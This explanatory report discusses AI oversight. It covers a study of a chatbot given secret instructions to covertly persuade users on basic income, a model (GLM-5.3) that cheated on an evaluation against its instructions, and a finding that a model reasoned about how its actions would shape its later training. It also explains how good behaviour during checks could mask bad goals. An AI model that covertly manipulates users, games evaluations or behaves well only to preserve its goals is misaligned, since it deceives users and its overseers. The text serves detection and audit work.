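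*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' own chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept using the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

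| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a scale of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the three-question scale, and indistinguishable from zero on the question about $1,500 a month. One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make its argument. After five weeks, it had said anything about basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the covert group still never heard the argument. Those who did got a median of 54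 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

On average, the participants noticed only slightly. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did, and there was no clear difference in how many messages the two groups sent.

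A company that tracked only trust and use would therefore have seen nothing wrong. Asking about persuasion directly would have revealed the problem, but only with a comparison group and enough people, since a single user's answer would have meant little. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power at 5% significance takes about 960 people in each group. The researchers also asked about basic income every week, and none of those seven surveys showed a detectable change in opinion.

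The small effect is reassuring because the researchers chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to keep chatting. But they also told the chatbot to be discreet and didn't train it to persuade, so a determined company might change opinions more. If even a 1-point change were real and applied to 100 million users, a million people would have changed sides, and none of them would have an obvious reason to complain.

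Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, in which outsiders regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and look for changes in its answers. This is a good remedy because covert persuasion has to appear in the text. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. One person would see only two or three mentions in eight weeks, but an auditor who ran 1,000 similar conversations would see about 34 and could compare that count with the count from an earlier version.

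An audit of answers won't reveal harm that builds up in users, such as gradually losing the ability to write without help. To detect such harm, a developer could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months, then compare how they and users of the newer version are doing. The comparison would miss any harm that both versions cause equally, so some studies also need people who don't use the product.

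### Work that nobody can read

A reviewer who reads 300 lines of code an hour would need nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to read a 500,000-line program written by an AI agent, and would still miss some of the errors. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. Users can't replace the reviewer, because they see only whether the program seems to work. The same problem arises with a short output if nobody available understands it.

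The best remedy is to replace opinions with checks that a computer can run.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test with a known answer | The program gives the right result in that case | Other cases, and whether it got the result in an acceptable way |
| A comparison with an older program | Both programs give the same results on the same inputs | Errors that both share, and anything only the new program does |
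| A formal proof | The program meets a written specification in every case the proof covers | Whether the specification is what people wanted |

Tests are the easiest of these to use. If the new program replaces an old one, engineers can run both on a million recorded requests and investigate only the cases where their outputs differ. But random tests can easily miss a rare fault, just as random reviews can, and an attacker looking for it won't choose inputs at random.

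A program or agent can also pass a test in the wrong way. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an evaluation by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, violated its instructions. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted such work as a success. Evaluators can add checks for cheating, but these can also be wrong. According to the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, the cheating check for one programming task was so broad that it could reject valid programs. The developer replaced it with inspection by an AI model, so the result again depends on a grader's judgement.

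A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a specification, written so that software can check every step. Nobody has to trust or even understand the AI model that wrote the proof, but people do have to get the specification right. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The specification also has to require that the returned list contain exactly the same items as the original.

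This still saves a lot of reading if the specification is ten pages long and the program is 500,000 lines. But "the payroll system never pays anyone twice" is much easier to specify than "its error messages are helpful", and no proof can establish that a business plan is wise or that a eulogy is tactful. Software can check the sums and quotations in such work, but checking the rest takes people who know the subject and have time to read the work.

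### Models that reason about their training

Every method so far treats good behaviour as evidence that a model will continue to behave well. A finding from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, weakens that inference. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training, and considered this when deciding what to do. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit such reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training. OpenAI has reported that one of its internal models sometimes did something similar during reinforcement learning.

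GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so its behavior isn't evidence that it was hiding bad ones. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them later.

Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only if a model with bad goals would be less likely to show it. Suppose a model with good goals passes 99% of checks and one with bad goals passes 90%. Fifty passes in a row are (0.99 / 0.90)⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely from the first model as from the second. But if the second model also passes 99% of checks because it takes their consequences into account, the ratio is 1, and even 50,000 passes would not help distinguish the two.

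Højmark and Newman recommend searching for this kind of reasoning throughout training, not only in the final checkpoint, and urge developers to disclose what they find. A product that trains on live feedback has no final checkpoint, so the search would have to continue as long as the training does.
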